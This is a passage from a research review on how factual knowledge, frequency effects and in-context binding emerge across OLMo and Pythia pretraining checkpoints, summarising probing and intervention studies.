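The order of the text also matters, since the model's present seems to depend much more on what it trained on last than on its training text as a whole. The associative year moved to match the stage-2 counts, even though stage 2 adds only about 1% to the 7B model's stage-1 tokens. If the year reflected all the text equally, stage 2 should barely have moved it, unless its text contained far more sentences of the relevant kind.

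This makes it important to separate how recently a model trained on a text from how late a year the text implies. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about people in sequence, using invented names so that nothing from pretraining could help. A linear probe could then distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names it had not trained on. When they trained the model on one of the earlier sets again, its names moved to the "most recent" end. These hidden states encode how recently the model trained on something, whatever the calendar date. In OLMo 2 the two kinds of recency coincide, because the last training stage also has text that implies a later year.

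An experiment could separate them by repeating stage 2 on the same schedule but with the years in its text shifted, as van Adrichem and colleagues did for fine-tuning. *Rewriting History* (2025) already provides a way to replace selected documents in OLMo 2's training batches, and uses it to suppress particular facts or make the model learn them earlier.

Another test would be to compare models that differ only in the date of their training text. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight such models, each with 4 billion parameters and trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. For more than 16,000 exam questions, they measured how much the probability of the question and its correct answer varied across the eight models. They then followed those questions through the checkpoints of six other models, including two sizes each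 of Pythia and first-generation OLMo.

At the earliest Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, the questions that varied most and those that varied least were about equally hard. By the end of training, the six models scored an average of 7.3 percentage points higher on the most variable questions than on the least variable, after adjusting for guessing. Controlling for several measures of difficulty reduced this gap to 1.4 points. The questions covered topics such as soap and meteorites, so the result concerns general knowledge rather than the present date.

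The eight models themselves would be more useful here because they share a design and a training setup, so a difference in their associative years could not come from a change in learning rate or from longer training. If the associative year rose steadily from the 2017 model to the 2024 model, that would show that the date of the text is enough to set it.

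## How often something is mentioned and when the model learns it

Even when the mix of training text stays the same, further training adds mentions of Lyon, France and everything else in the text. A score that rises between two checkpoints could therefore reflect longer training in general or more mentions of the item being tested. Researchers can try to separate these explanations because some items occur thousands of times more often than others in the same text.

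### Counting exposure

A model's exposure to an entity is the number of times the entity has appeared in its training text up to a given checkpoint. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, write this as count_t(e) for entity e and training step t. The count for a pair, count_t(e₁, e₂), is the number of times the two entities have appeared together, usually in the same document or training sequence.

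Computing such a count requires the training text and the order in which the model processed it, and both are available for Pythia and OLMo. In OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. If those mentions are spread evenly, OLMo 2 7B has processed about 475,000 mentions of China and 7,000 of Luxembourg by step 1,000, so even a small country is not rare in absolute terms by that point.

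For Pythia, Biderman and colleagues (2023) counted how often the important entities in each trivia question had appeared together before a given checkpoint. Accuracy rose with the count mainly in the larger models, while models with less than 1 billion parameters did poorly however common the entities were. On multiplication problems, the gap in accuracy between problems with the most common numbers and those with the least common widened during training.

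Most studies count strings of characters, which only approximates how often an entity is mentioned. A count for "Georgia" combines the country, the US state and people with that name, and it misses sentences that refer to any of them only by a pronoun. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, measured this problem on Wikipedia after linking each mention to a particular entity. When they searched for an entity's main name, up to 16% of the passages they found were not about that entity. Adding its other names and ignoring capitalization raised the share to as much as 73%.

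### When a relation becomes linear

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined how exposure affects the form in which a model represents a fact. They used a test from Hernandez and colleagues (2023), *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, which applies to relations such as country to capital. Let s be the hidden state at the last token of "France" in one of the model's layers, and o the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "Paris". The layers in between compute o from s by a complicated function F. The test asks whether a single linear map can do nearly the same for every country:

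o ≈ Ws + b.

A probe would fit W to a list of correct capitals. Here W comes from the model's own computation. For each example country i, the researchers calculate the Jacobian Jᵢ, a table of how much each number in the output F(sᵢ) changes when each number in sᵢ changes slightly. They then average over eight examples:

W = mean of Jᵢ, b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ).

There are two measures of how good this map is. Faithfulness is the share of countries for which Ws + b leads to the same next token as the full model. Causality is a test by intervention. To make the model treat France as if it were Italy, the researchers add

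Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the hidden state for France, where o′ is the final hidden state for Italy and W⁻¹ is an approximate inverse of W. Causality is the share of such edits after which the model gives the other country's capital.

A model can recall the facts in a relation without representing the relation in this form. GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, named the chief executives of 69 companies correctly, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried had a faithfulness above 6% on that relation. The test therefore shows when one kind of representation appears, which may happen after the model can recall the facts, or never.

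Merullo and colleagues applied the test to 25 factual relations in GPT-J and in the first-generation OLMo 1B and 7B. For OLMo they used eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and reconstructed the training batches to count how often each subject and object had appeared in the same sequence. For GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile like Pythia, they had only counts for the whole corpus.

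A relation's average co-occurrence count correlated strongly with its causality (r = 0.82). Mean causality exceeded 0.9 once the average count was above a threshold, which differed between models:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 1,097 |
| OLMo 7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo 1B | 4,447 |

(The paper's abstract gives the first two in the opposite order.) Within the OLMo family, the smaller model needed more than twice as many co-occurrences as the larger one. But GPT-J, which is slightly smaller than OLMo 7B, needed about half as many as OLMo 7B, so size can't be the only factor. GPT-J and OLMo 7B trained on different text, and the counting methods differed.

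Count and causality were linked at every stage of pretraining. At 41 billion tokens, about 10,000 steps into OLMo 7B's training, relations whose pairs were common enough usually had a good linear map already. Some relations with rare pairs still had a poor one at the end of training, though others became linear even below the threshold.

### Reading a training curve as a curve of exposure

If a representation forms when exposure reaches a threshold, its onset depends on how common the relevant text is. Suppose a pair co-occurs ρ times per billion tokens, at a steady rate, and the model needs k co-occurrences. The onset, in billions of tokens, is then

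T = k / ρ.

With OLMo 7B's threshold of about 2,000 co-occurrences, a relation whose pairs co-occur 50 times per billion tokens would become linear after 40 billion tokens. A relation whose pairs co-occur once per billion tokens would need 2 trillion, most of the training run. The model might learn both in the same way, with the difference in timing due entirely to how often the pairs appear together in the text.

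This affects any comparison between kinds of world state. If a probe for city locations reached its threshold long before a probe for the founding dates of companies, the reason might only be that web text mentions the cities more often. A researcher could test this by plotting the score against the number of mentions so far instead of the training step. If common and rare items then followed the same curve, exposure would be enough to explain the difference in timing. For coordinates, the only evidence of this kind is a mild tendency of finished Pythia models to make smaller errors on places in frequently mentioned countries, and the same plot would improve on it.

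A simple co-occurrence count may still leave much unexplained. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness for 28 relations in the finished OLMo 3 7B. The rank correlation between faithfulness and co-occurrence was only 0.46, compared with 0.57 for object frequency alone and 0.14 for subject frequency.

A better predictor, at 0.74, came from the model's hidden states. For each subject, Rohweder and colleagues used a neutral prompt such as "France is known for" to estimate which words the model was likely to produce, without using any information about the relation, and checked how high the answer ranked. They conclude that a relation tends to be linear when the subject alone makes the answer likely. This is compatible with Merullo and colleagues' results, since "France" may lead so easily to "Paris" because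 text mentions them together. The two studies also measured different things, since a map can predict the model's answers well without giving researchers a way to change them.

The count also weights old and recent mentions equally. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues added new passages to the training text at several OLMo checkpoints and measured how quickly the model lost what it learned from them. They extrapolated that OLMo 7B's gain in memorisation from repeated passages would disappear after about 100 billion more tokens at an early checkpoint and 390 billion at a late one. A fact that appeared 2,000 times near the start of training and never again might therefore be lost by the end.

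Gottesman and colleagues found that models they trained on Wikipedia both learned and forgot facts. Over the course of training, their 1-billion-parameter model forgot roughly 5% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times between two checkpoints, and learned 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. The wording of the text may matter too. Among the most frequent facts, the model was more often right about those that the text stated with both names rather than with words like "he" or "the team".

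### Factual recall at OLMo 7B's checkpoints

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tests the threshold idea. The study followed 160 facts through 40 checkpoints of the first-generation OLMo 7B, from step 5,000 to step 200,000, and in the finished model. One group of relations mostly concerned places, such as capitals and company headquarters, while the other had people's names as answers, such as the director of a film.

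Accuracy on the place group first reached 80% at step 25,000, or about 105 billion tokens. Accuracy on the name group reached 80% at step 70,000, or about 290 billion tokens. On average, each entity in the place group appeared about 92,000 times in the corpus, and each entity in the name group about 2,000 times. This order is what one would expect if the model learns entities earlier when they are mentioned more often.

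The delay was much shorter than a single threshold would predict. With a 46-fold difference in frequency, the names should have taken 46 times as many tokens, which is more than the whole training run, but they took less than three times as many. Part of the discrepancy may arise because Hakimi and colleagues kept only facts that the finished model answered with high confidence, which excludes any names it never learned. They also counted each entity separately, and a film may be rare while most of the passages that mention it also name its director.

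Hakimi and colleagues then looked at which parts of the network contributed to the answers. OLMo 7B has 1,024 attention heads, which move information from one token to another. At the first checkpoint, 113 heads contributed regularly, most of them to all kinds of tokens in the prompts. In the finished model, 423 did, including many that were active only for the answers to one relation or one fact. The heads for single facts changed the most. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, were more stable, but the researchers treated each layer as one unit and so could not detect changes inside it.

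Only about a fifth of the heads that had a single-fact role in either the finished model or the last checkpoint before it had that role in both. But the two are about 450,000 steps apart, so heads may not be changing roles constantly. General heads seem to come before specialised ones, but it is less clear how quickly the specialised ones are replaced.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Recall in English reached about 80% by step 50,000 and improved little after that. Across all the languages, a fact's frequency correlated only weakly with recall at steps 5,000 and 10,000, but the correlation was 0.95 at step 30,000 and 0.93 at step 400,000.

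The weak early correlation is surprising because Merullo and colleagues found a clear effect of frequency on linear maps in this model at step 10,000. A likely explanation is that Liu, Wang and colleagues used a harder test. It required the complete answer to a question, which the model may not have been able to give at that stage even when its hidden states contained the fact.

The later correlations also exaggerate how well frequency predicts whether a model knows a particular fact. They average over many facts and combine English, where most facts are common and the model does well, with languages where neither is true. Within English, the best rule was to predict a correct answer for any fact whose subject and object appeared together in at least 108 documents. This rule was right 82% of the time, hardly better than predicting that the model would answer every question correctly.

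### Separating frequency from knowledge

In all of these studies, exposure helps the model get the right answer, but it can also make the model appear to have knowledge that it lacks. Chan and colleagues studied this with questions that compare two entities, such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo 2's training text, so a model that just picks the more common name will answer "France".

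They used nine comparisons:

- countries by area
- US states by area and by population
- people by year of birth
- films by release year and by box-office takings
- universities by endowment, founding year and number of students.

Each came in two versions, one where the correct answer was the larger or later item and one where it was the smaller or earlier, for a total of 18 tasks. The prompts were unfinished sentences, and the model's choice was the name with the higher probability at the first token where the two names differ. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first name would score exactly 50%.

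To find out what drove the choices at each checkpoint, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to them:

P(model chooses e₁) = σ(a + b log(count_t(e₁) / count_t(e₂)) + c log(v₁ / v₂)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), e₁ is the entity mentioned first, and v₁ and v₂ are the true values, in this case the areas. The constant a captures any preference for the first or second position. With France first and Brazil second, the frequency term is log(3.1) ≈ 1.1, which favours France, and the value term is log(0.065) ≈ −2.7, which favours Brazil. The fitted weights b and c show which of the two the model's choices follow.

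Each predictor's score is how much worse the regression became without it. If the regression matched 80% of the model's choices with all three predictors and 72% without frequency, frequency would score 8 points. The score counts only what the other predictors cannot explain. Large countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation between log area and log frequency is 0.62), so some of the influence of area and frequency may not appear in either score.

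### Three phases in OLMo 2

Chan and colleagues tested 26 checkpoints of each of the four OLMo 2 models on country area. In all four, frequency mattered most at the earliest checkpoints, but position soon mattered more. Only the two larger models later chose by true area.

| Model | Accuracy at step 1,000 | Accuracy at last checkpoint tested | Choices begin to follow true area |
|---|---|---|---|
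| OLMo 2 1B | 60% | 61% | never |
| OLMo 2 7B | 65% | 65% | never |
| OLMo 2 13B | 67% | 74% | about 1 trillion tokens |
| OLMo 2 32B | 56% | 85% | about 400 billion tokens |

Accuracy alone would have given a misleading date for when the models learned the areas of countries. The 13B model scored 68% both after 17 billion tokens, when it was relying on heuristics, and after 1 trillion, when it was beginning to use true area. With a fixed threshold of 65%, both the 7B and the 13B model would appear to have learned the areas by their first checkpoint. Early success on similar comparisons, such as which of two cities has more people, needs to be checked against a rule that picks the more common name.

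The 1B and 7B models may still have information about area despite failing this test, which is behavioural. A probe might find areas in their hidden states. Comparing numbers is not in itself the obstacle, since much smaller Pythia models could continue a range of years with a later year after about 2 billion tokens of training. But in that task the prompt included the earlier year, whereas here the model has to retrieve two areas and then compare them, and it could fail at either step.

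For the other comparisons, Chan and colleagues focused on the 32B model. At its first checkpoint, after about 9 billion tokens, frequency was the strongest predictor in 15 of the 18 tasks. These included eight of the nine that ask for the smaller or earlier item, where the more common name is usually the wrong answer. The frequency phase is therefore unlikely to be early knowledge of the values. A model that gave common words more probability regardless of the question would behave the same way.

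Later in training, the tasks diverged. When comparing birth years after 84 billion tokens, the model chose the person mentioned second for 73% of pairs, regardless of which person that was. When comparing universities by number of students, it was still influenced by position after 5 trillion tokens. Some tasks skipped a phase, and on some the model never came to rely on the true values. But when two phases did appear in a task, they mostly came in the same order as in other tasks.

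### The first 1,000 steps

The first OLMo 2 checkpoint after initialisation in this study is step 1,000, and part of the frequency phase could be over by then. Chan and colleagues therefore retrained OLMo 2 1B from random weights for 1,000 steps, using Ai2's recipe, and tested it every 200 steps on the nine tasks where the correct answer is the larger or later item.

Frequency was the strongest predictor in seven of the nine at all five checkpoints. Its score for the area of US states fell from 21 points at step 200, after 0.4 billion tokens, to 8 points at step 1,000. Its score for country area was between 5 and 8 points throughout.

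In the other two tasks, box-office takings and state population, the true value was the strongest predictor. Chan and colleagues regard this as noise because the 1B model does poorly on both tasks even at the end of training. But the score for box office reached 5.4 points, while one of their seven frequency results, for film release years, never exceeded 2. If the box-office result is noise, the release-year result may well be too, so the rerun is good evidence of an early frequency phase in about six of the tasks.

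### Small models trained on altered text

To find out whether the text causes these phases, Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on mixtures they controlled. They trained each model for two passes over about 1 billion tokens and repeated each run with three random seeds. Models of this size did not learn the comparisons from ordinary text, so the researchers added sentences that state the right answer in the same form as the test.

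In the first experiment, on country area, they varied the share of these added sentences.

| Share of added sentences | Tokens per pass | What followed the frequency phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | position, until the end |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | position, until the end |
| 0.1% | 1 million | position, then true value from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | 10 million | true value within 1,000 steps, with no position phase |

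The frequency phase came first and was almost identical in all four cases. It peaked at step 200, after about 50 million tokens, and had faded by step 1,000. The amount of relevant text therefore determined whether and when the model learned the comparison, but had no visible effect on the frequency phase.

The models could have memorised the answer for each pair of countries, so Chan and colleagues trained another model without any sentences about a fifth of the pairs. Its choices on those pairs came to follow true area about as closely as its choices on the others, which rules out pair-by-pair memorisation. But the model could have learned a ranking of countries by size from the sentences about other pairs, which still included every country, rather than learning areas from ordinary text.

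The second experiment changed how often each country appeared. In ordinary text, a few countries account for most mentions, and in the mixture that imitated this, the most common country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least common. Chan and colleagues selected other passages to make the counts nearly equal and balanced the added sentences in the same way, which reduced the ratio to 11. The frequency phase then almost disappeared, and true value became important sooner and ended with a higher score. The results were similar when the models compared countries by GDP.

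For people's birth years, the added sentences mattered most. Ordinary text mentions most people so rarely that these sentences probably made up more of the model's exposure to them. When the text was left uneven, the frequency phase never ended completely, and even late in training, models were more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name.

### What is causal and what is correlation

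For the small models, these experiments establish that changing the text changes which phases appear and when. The evidence is strongest for the share of added sentences, because the rest of the mixture stayed almost the same. Evening out the mentions was less precise, because Chan and colleagues had to replace many passages about common countries with passages about rare ones, which changed the topics along with the counts. They acknowledge that some of the effect could come from the new topics.

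For OLMo 2, the evidence is still correlational. The same phases appear in the same order, and frequency predicts the early choices in the regression, but nobody has trained a 32B model on text with a different distribution of countries. The comparison between the four models also doesn't isolate the effect of size, since they differ in batch size and length of training. A larger model may plausibly need less relevant text to learn a comparison, which would fit both the small experiments and the lower threshold that Merullo and colleagues found for OLMo 7B than for OLMo 1B. A direct test would have to control exposure during training, as *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) did by adjusting how often invented facts appeared within a single pretraining run.

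## Which fact belongs to whom: binding across OLMo 2 checkpoints

Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." followed by the question "What does Bob eat?" The answer exists only in the prompt. The model has to link each person to the food they eat, then use the name in the question to find the right food. A model that just copies one of the foods will be right half the time.

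This is the simplest form of binding, because the facts don't change after the text states them. Researchers have tested it at checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia, and the most detailed results are for OLMo 2 7B.

### How a model can keep pairs together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, argued that models give each pair a tag, which they call a binding identifier. The tag is a vector that the model adds to the hidden states of both members of the pair. For an attribute a in pair k, such as the country where the k-th person lives, the hidden state is roughly

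f(a) + b(k),

where f(a) depends only on the country and b(k) only on the pair's number. The hidden state for the person has the same form, with vectors of its own. To answer a question about someone, the model looks for the country whose tag goes with that person's.

They tested this by exchanging the tags of two countries. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many prompts, then added it to one country's hidden state and subtracted it from the other's. Before the exchange, LLaMA-30B, an older Meta model, answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. Afterward it answered at most 3% correctly, as it would if each person now had the other's country. When they also exchanged the people's tags, so that the original pairs matched again, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead made almost no difference.

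Feng and Steinhardt found binding identifiers in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model, with clearer effects in larger ones, but they tested only finished models.

A question can lead to the right pair in more than one way. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated three of them by designing prompts on which each would give a different answer. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In a second prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. They ran the first prompt, but replaced the hidden state at its last token with the one from the second prompt. The new answer depends on what that hidden state contains:

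- If it contains a place in the list ("second"), the answer is "jam", because Joe is second in the first prompt. This is positional retrieval.
- If it contains the name "Ann", the answer is "ale". This is lexical retrieval.
- If it contains a pointer to the answer word itself, the answer is "pie". This is reflexive retrieval.

All nine finished Gemma, Qwen and Llama models tested used a mixture of positional retrieval and two other mechanisms. Positional retrieval dominated at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of a list of 20, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, because the position signal spread over neighbouring items, and the other two mechanisms compensated.

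*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) found positional and lexical information in separate parts of the signal that attention heads use to choose which earlier token to read. In Llama 3.1 8B, positional information took up two or three dimensions and lexical information nine or ten. Swapping either part between two items moved some of the attention from one item to the other, and swapping both moved most of it.

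### The order-of-mention hypothesis

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, developed the positional account into a precise hypothesis and tested it during training. It concerns the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. For a question about the p-th fact in the prompt, the hypothesis is that

h = c + a_p + ε.

Here c is an offset that is the same for every question about that prompt, a_p is an address for the p-th fact, and ε is a small error. The addresses are the same in every prompt, so a₂ contains no information about Bob or pears. Later layers use a₂ to retrieve the second fact in the prompt.

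The hypothesis makes a prediction about what happens when the facts swap places. Leave out the error, and switch the question from Alice to Bob. If Alice's fact comes first, the hidden state changes by

(c + a₂) − (c + a₁) = a₂ − a₁.

If Bob's fact comes first, the same switch changes it by

(c′ + a₁) − (c′ + a₂) = −(a₂ − a₁).

The two changes should therefore point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. If the hidden state depended on the person named in the question, the change would be the same in both arrangements and the cosine would be +1. In finished versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, Zhou measured cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85.

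A second measure is the R² of the addresses. Zhou took prompts with four facts, subtracted from each hidden state its prompt's average over the four questions, and averaged the results by order of mention. These four averages explained 66% of the variation in prompts with new names in Qwen, 29% in Gemma and 49% in Llama.

### The ordinal vector and its controls

Zhou defines an ordinal vector as the average change from a question about one position to a question about another. If all prompts share the same addresses, adding the vector from first to second position should make a model answer with the second fact of any list. For example, if a list begins with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth, and the question is about Petra, the model should answer "amaranth" when the vector is added.

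Zhou added the vector once, at one layer and one token, and left the question unchanged. Each list had four facts because, with only two, anything that disturbed the first answer might produce the second by default. Qwen gave the target answer in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%. Random directions of the same length almost never produced it. To set an upper limit, Zhou replaced the hidden state with the one that the same prompt produces when the question is about the target fact. This worked in 92% to 97% of cases.

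Other controls tested what the vector represents. Vectors computed from the question alone, or from a list of the names without the facts, produced the target at most 4% of the time. To separate the order of facts from the order of names, Zhou used lists in which one fact has two subjects, such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In Qwen, vectors chosen by the order of facts gave the expected answer in 65% of cases, while those chosen by the order of names never did. When filler text separated order from distance in tokens, answers followed the order of mention much more often than the distance, though the margin was smaller in Llama than in the other two models.

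### Ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B

Zhou ran the main tests on nine stage-1 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from step 1,000 to the end of the stage, and on the released model. The cosines and edits are from layer 16, while R² is the highest value across layers. The last three columns show how often the model gave the target answer after each kind of edit.

| Tokens | Correct answers, no edit | Cosine when facts swap | Address R² | Ordinal vector | Random direction | Upper limit |
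|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1.3% | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 17 billion | 24.9% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 16.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| 42 billion | 50.0% | −0.61 | 0.52 | 25.1% | 14.6% | 31.5% |
| 105 billion | 63.9% | −0.74 | 0.61 | 23.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| 210 billion | 67.4% | −0.74 | 0.74 | 50.1% | 9.3% | 56.8% |
| 416 billion | 79.9% | −0.71 | 0.71 | 46.0% | 6.3% | 55.9% |
| 839 billion | 86.1% | −0.56 | 0.62 | 21.7% | 4.6% | 29.7% |
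| 1.7 trillion | 91.5% | −0.65 | 0.69 | 23.5% | 2.0% | 35.9% |
| 3.9 trillion | 89.2% | −0.59 | 0.66 | 14.6% | 2.5% | 24.3% |
| Released model | 92.4% | −0.78 | 0.71 | 33.1% | 1.8% | 61.8% |

The cosine falls from almost +1 at step 1,000 to clearly negative at step 10,000, changing sign after step 4,000. Zhou describes this as a switch from organising questions by the named person to organising them by order of mention. The later organisation by order of mention is better supported than the earlier one by name. The two questions differ only in a name, so a network that merely passed the words of the question on to its last token would also have a cosine near +1, perhaps even before training. Step 0 would be a useful comparison.

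At 17 billion tokens, the model answered 24.9% of the questions correctly, the rate expected from guessing among four foods, but R² was already 0.29. By this comparison, the addresses began to form before the model could use them. However, the model may have been doing slightly better than guessing. With a random direction added, which should hardly affect its answers, it named each wrong food about 16% of the time on average. That suggests it named the right food about one and a half times as often as each wrong one, and that roughly a quarter of its answers named none of the four.

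The two-subject and filler-text controls covered only Qwen, Gemma and Llama. In the OLMo 2 lists, the second fact also contains the second name and is usually about the same distance from the question. The checkpoints therefore show when OLMo 2 7B came to represent some kind of position in the list, but we have to infer from other models that it counts facts rather than names or distance.

### Measures that come and go

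The cosine and R² stay within a fairly narrow range after early training, but the effect of the ordinal vector keeps changing. The vector produces the target answer 50% of the time at 210 billion tokens, 15% at 3.9 trillion and 33% in the released model. The model answers more questions correctly over the same period, so it has not lost the ability to bind.

Part of the explanation is that Zhou always edited layer 16, which an automatic rule had picked as the best layer in the released model. At 17 billion, 105 billion and 3.9 trillion tokens, the same rule would have picked layer 22. The problem shows in the upper limit, which falls from 57% at 210 billion tokens to 24% at 3.9 trillion. By then, even inserting the correct hidden state for the target question at layer 16 often failed to change the answer.

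A fairer comparison is the ordinal vector's effect as a share of the upper limit, after subtracting the random-direction score from both. That share is 86% at 210 billion tokens, 56% at 3.9 trillion and 52% in the released model. So most of the drop comes from layer 16 losing influence, but the addresses at that layer also seem to become less interchangeable between prompts. Testing only the ordinal vector at a fixed layer might have suggested that the model learned the addresses and then partly forgot them.

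Zhou also looked at how the process is spread over the layers. In finished models, there are three zones:

- In a "shared address" zone, the ordinal vector produces the target answer at least 10% of the time.
- In a "whole-state" zone, the ordinal vector fails, but an entire hidden state from another prompt still makes the model answer with its own fact at the other prompt's position.
- In a "content" zone near the output, the transplanted state brings the first token of the other prompt's answer with it at least half the time.

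In OLMo 2 7B, the shared-address zone appears at 42 billion tokens, is missing at 105 billion, returns from 210 billion to 1.7 trillion, and is missing again at 3.9 trillion. The content zone appears at 416 billion. All three zones first appear together at 839 billion, separated by layers that meet no threshold. They form one continuous sequence only in the released model.

The disappearances probably overstate the change. In the larger test at layer 16, the ordinal vector beat random directions by 10.5 points at 42 billion tokens, 12.4 at 105 billion and 12.1 at 3.9 trillion. Zhou mapped the zones with fewer prompts, and counted the shared-address zone as present at the first of these checkpoints and absent at the other two. The scores are so close to a 10% threshold that small differences in the prompts could decide whether the zone counts as present.

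It is also unclear what made the sequence continuous at the end. No checkpoint between the end of stage 1 and the released model was tested, so the new text, the learning-rate schedule or the averaging of stage-2 runs could each be responsible. Testing the stage-2 checkpoints that Ai2 has published could rule some of these out.

### Looking up a label by category

In Zhou's lists, the name in the question also appears in the fact. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a harder kind of binding in which the model has no word to match. Their prompts contain several sentences, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label. For example, two sentences about food might be labeled "foo" and two glowing reviews "bar". The prompt ends with a new sentence about food, for which the correct label is "foo".

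Gao and Gao found that in three finished models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, attention heads in the middle layers write each sentence's category into the hidden state of the label that follows it. Later heads match the new sentence's category against these stored categories and copy the corresponding label. When no label in the prompt has appeared twice, those later heads attend mostly to the start of the prompt, and the model tends not to give any label. They call this the null action.

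They then looked for three behaviours at six checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and five of OLMo 2 7B, with 30 prompts per measurement.

| Behaviour | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a label that has appeared twice | at the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | at the first checkpoint (42 billion) |
| Gives no label when none has repeated | between 315 and 839 billion | at the first checkpoint |
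| Prefers the label of the right category | never | by 630 billion |

Gao and Gao conclude that the parts of the circuit form in a fixed order, with copying first, the null action second and lookup by category last. This order makes sense because a model needs a way to copy labels before it can choose which one to copy. But they did not see all three parts form in either model. Copying came before the null action in the 1B model, and the null action came before lookup by category in the 7B model. The full order combines these two results and assumes that both sizes develop in the same way.

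One experiment gives some reason to doubt this assumption. When Gao and Gao disabled the heads that detect repeated labels, the trained 1B model gave a label more often on prompts where no label had repeated, while the trained 7B model gave one less often. The same behaviour may therefore have different causes in the two models.

The evidence for lookup by category in the 7B model is also modest. At 630 billion tokens, the model was right on 20 of 30 prompts (67%), and random guessing between two labels would do at least that well about one time in twenty. Its average preference for the right label was positive at 3.9 trillion tokens too, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

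Together with Zhou's results, this means that when binding appeared in OLMo 2 7B's training depended on the test. The model represented the place of a fact in a list by 42 billion tokens, but the first sign of choosing a label by category came at 630 billion. The difference could reflect two mechanisms, or one mechanism that works earlier in training when the question repeats a word from the text.

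### Binding at Pythia's checkpoints

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tracked binding in five sizes of Pythia. Their prompts list pairs in the form "entity: task", add some distracting tokens, and end with "The task for [entity] is:", using an entity from the list. They test whether a linear probe can read the right task from the hidden state at the last token. With six pairs, picking a listed task at random would be right 17% of the time.

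At 160M and 410M parameters, the probe's accuracy stayed near this baseline throughout training. At 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B, it rose to 65–71% at a fixed middle layer. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran a separate version of the experiment on every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, using a layer they had chosen beforehand. The probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's own answers reached only 61%. *Legible Failures* (2026) had already reported that a fully trained model's hidden states often retain the correct pair when its answer is wrong.

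We can't tell from this whether the probe succeeded earlier than the model. The estimated lag was about 15% in training steps, but the uncertainty range included zero. The probe already beat the baseline at the first checkpoint, so we can't measure when it started to do so. A 15% lag would be undetectable in Zhou's results, where neighbouring early checkpoints are a factor of 2.5 to 4 apart.

They also pushed hidden states directly towards the correct answer on questions that Pythia-1.4B had got wrong. This corrected 3% of the errors at step 1,000, 80% at step 8,000 and 89% at the end of training. Random pushes of the same size corrected 4% at step 8,000. The pushes were large, at half the length of the hidden state. The results show when in training the later layers could output a word when given a strong signal for it, which may have little to do with how the model finds the right pair.

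For OLMo 2, Ravulapalli and Chadha report that the probe's accuracy rose during training at 1B and 13B. They did not release the code that produced these results, and their 7B series, which stops at 34 billion tokens, shows no clear trend. Their post-training results for OLMo 2 7B are more informative. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's errors on 400 questions fell from 194 to 58, and the probe's accuracy rose from 79% to 95%. As with the current year, a model can improve considerably at this kind of question after pretraining ends.

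A network can also answer correctly by some other method before it develops a more general mechanism. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to complete patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary tokens. To test whether a network represented the pattern separately from the tokens, they swapped that part of its hidden state and counted how often the answer switched to the other pattern. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks generalised to new sequences while the swap worked only 5% of the time, but the success rate rose sharply after much longer training. With 500 tokens or more, the swap worked nearly every time as soon as the networks could do the task. Li and Webb report that the variety of the training data also determined whether binding identifiers formed in a pairing task.

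### What a floor effect does to dates

Gao and Gao also tested Pythia-1.4B at six checkpoints, and it scored at chance on their task every time. They rightly drew no conclusion about the order in which its parts formed. Yet a probe could identify the correct pair in this same model 97% of the time, and the model answered 61% of the simpler questions correctly. It had learned some kind of binding, but the labelling task was too hard to reveal it.

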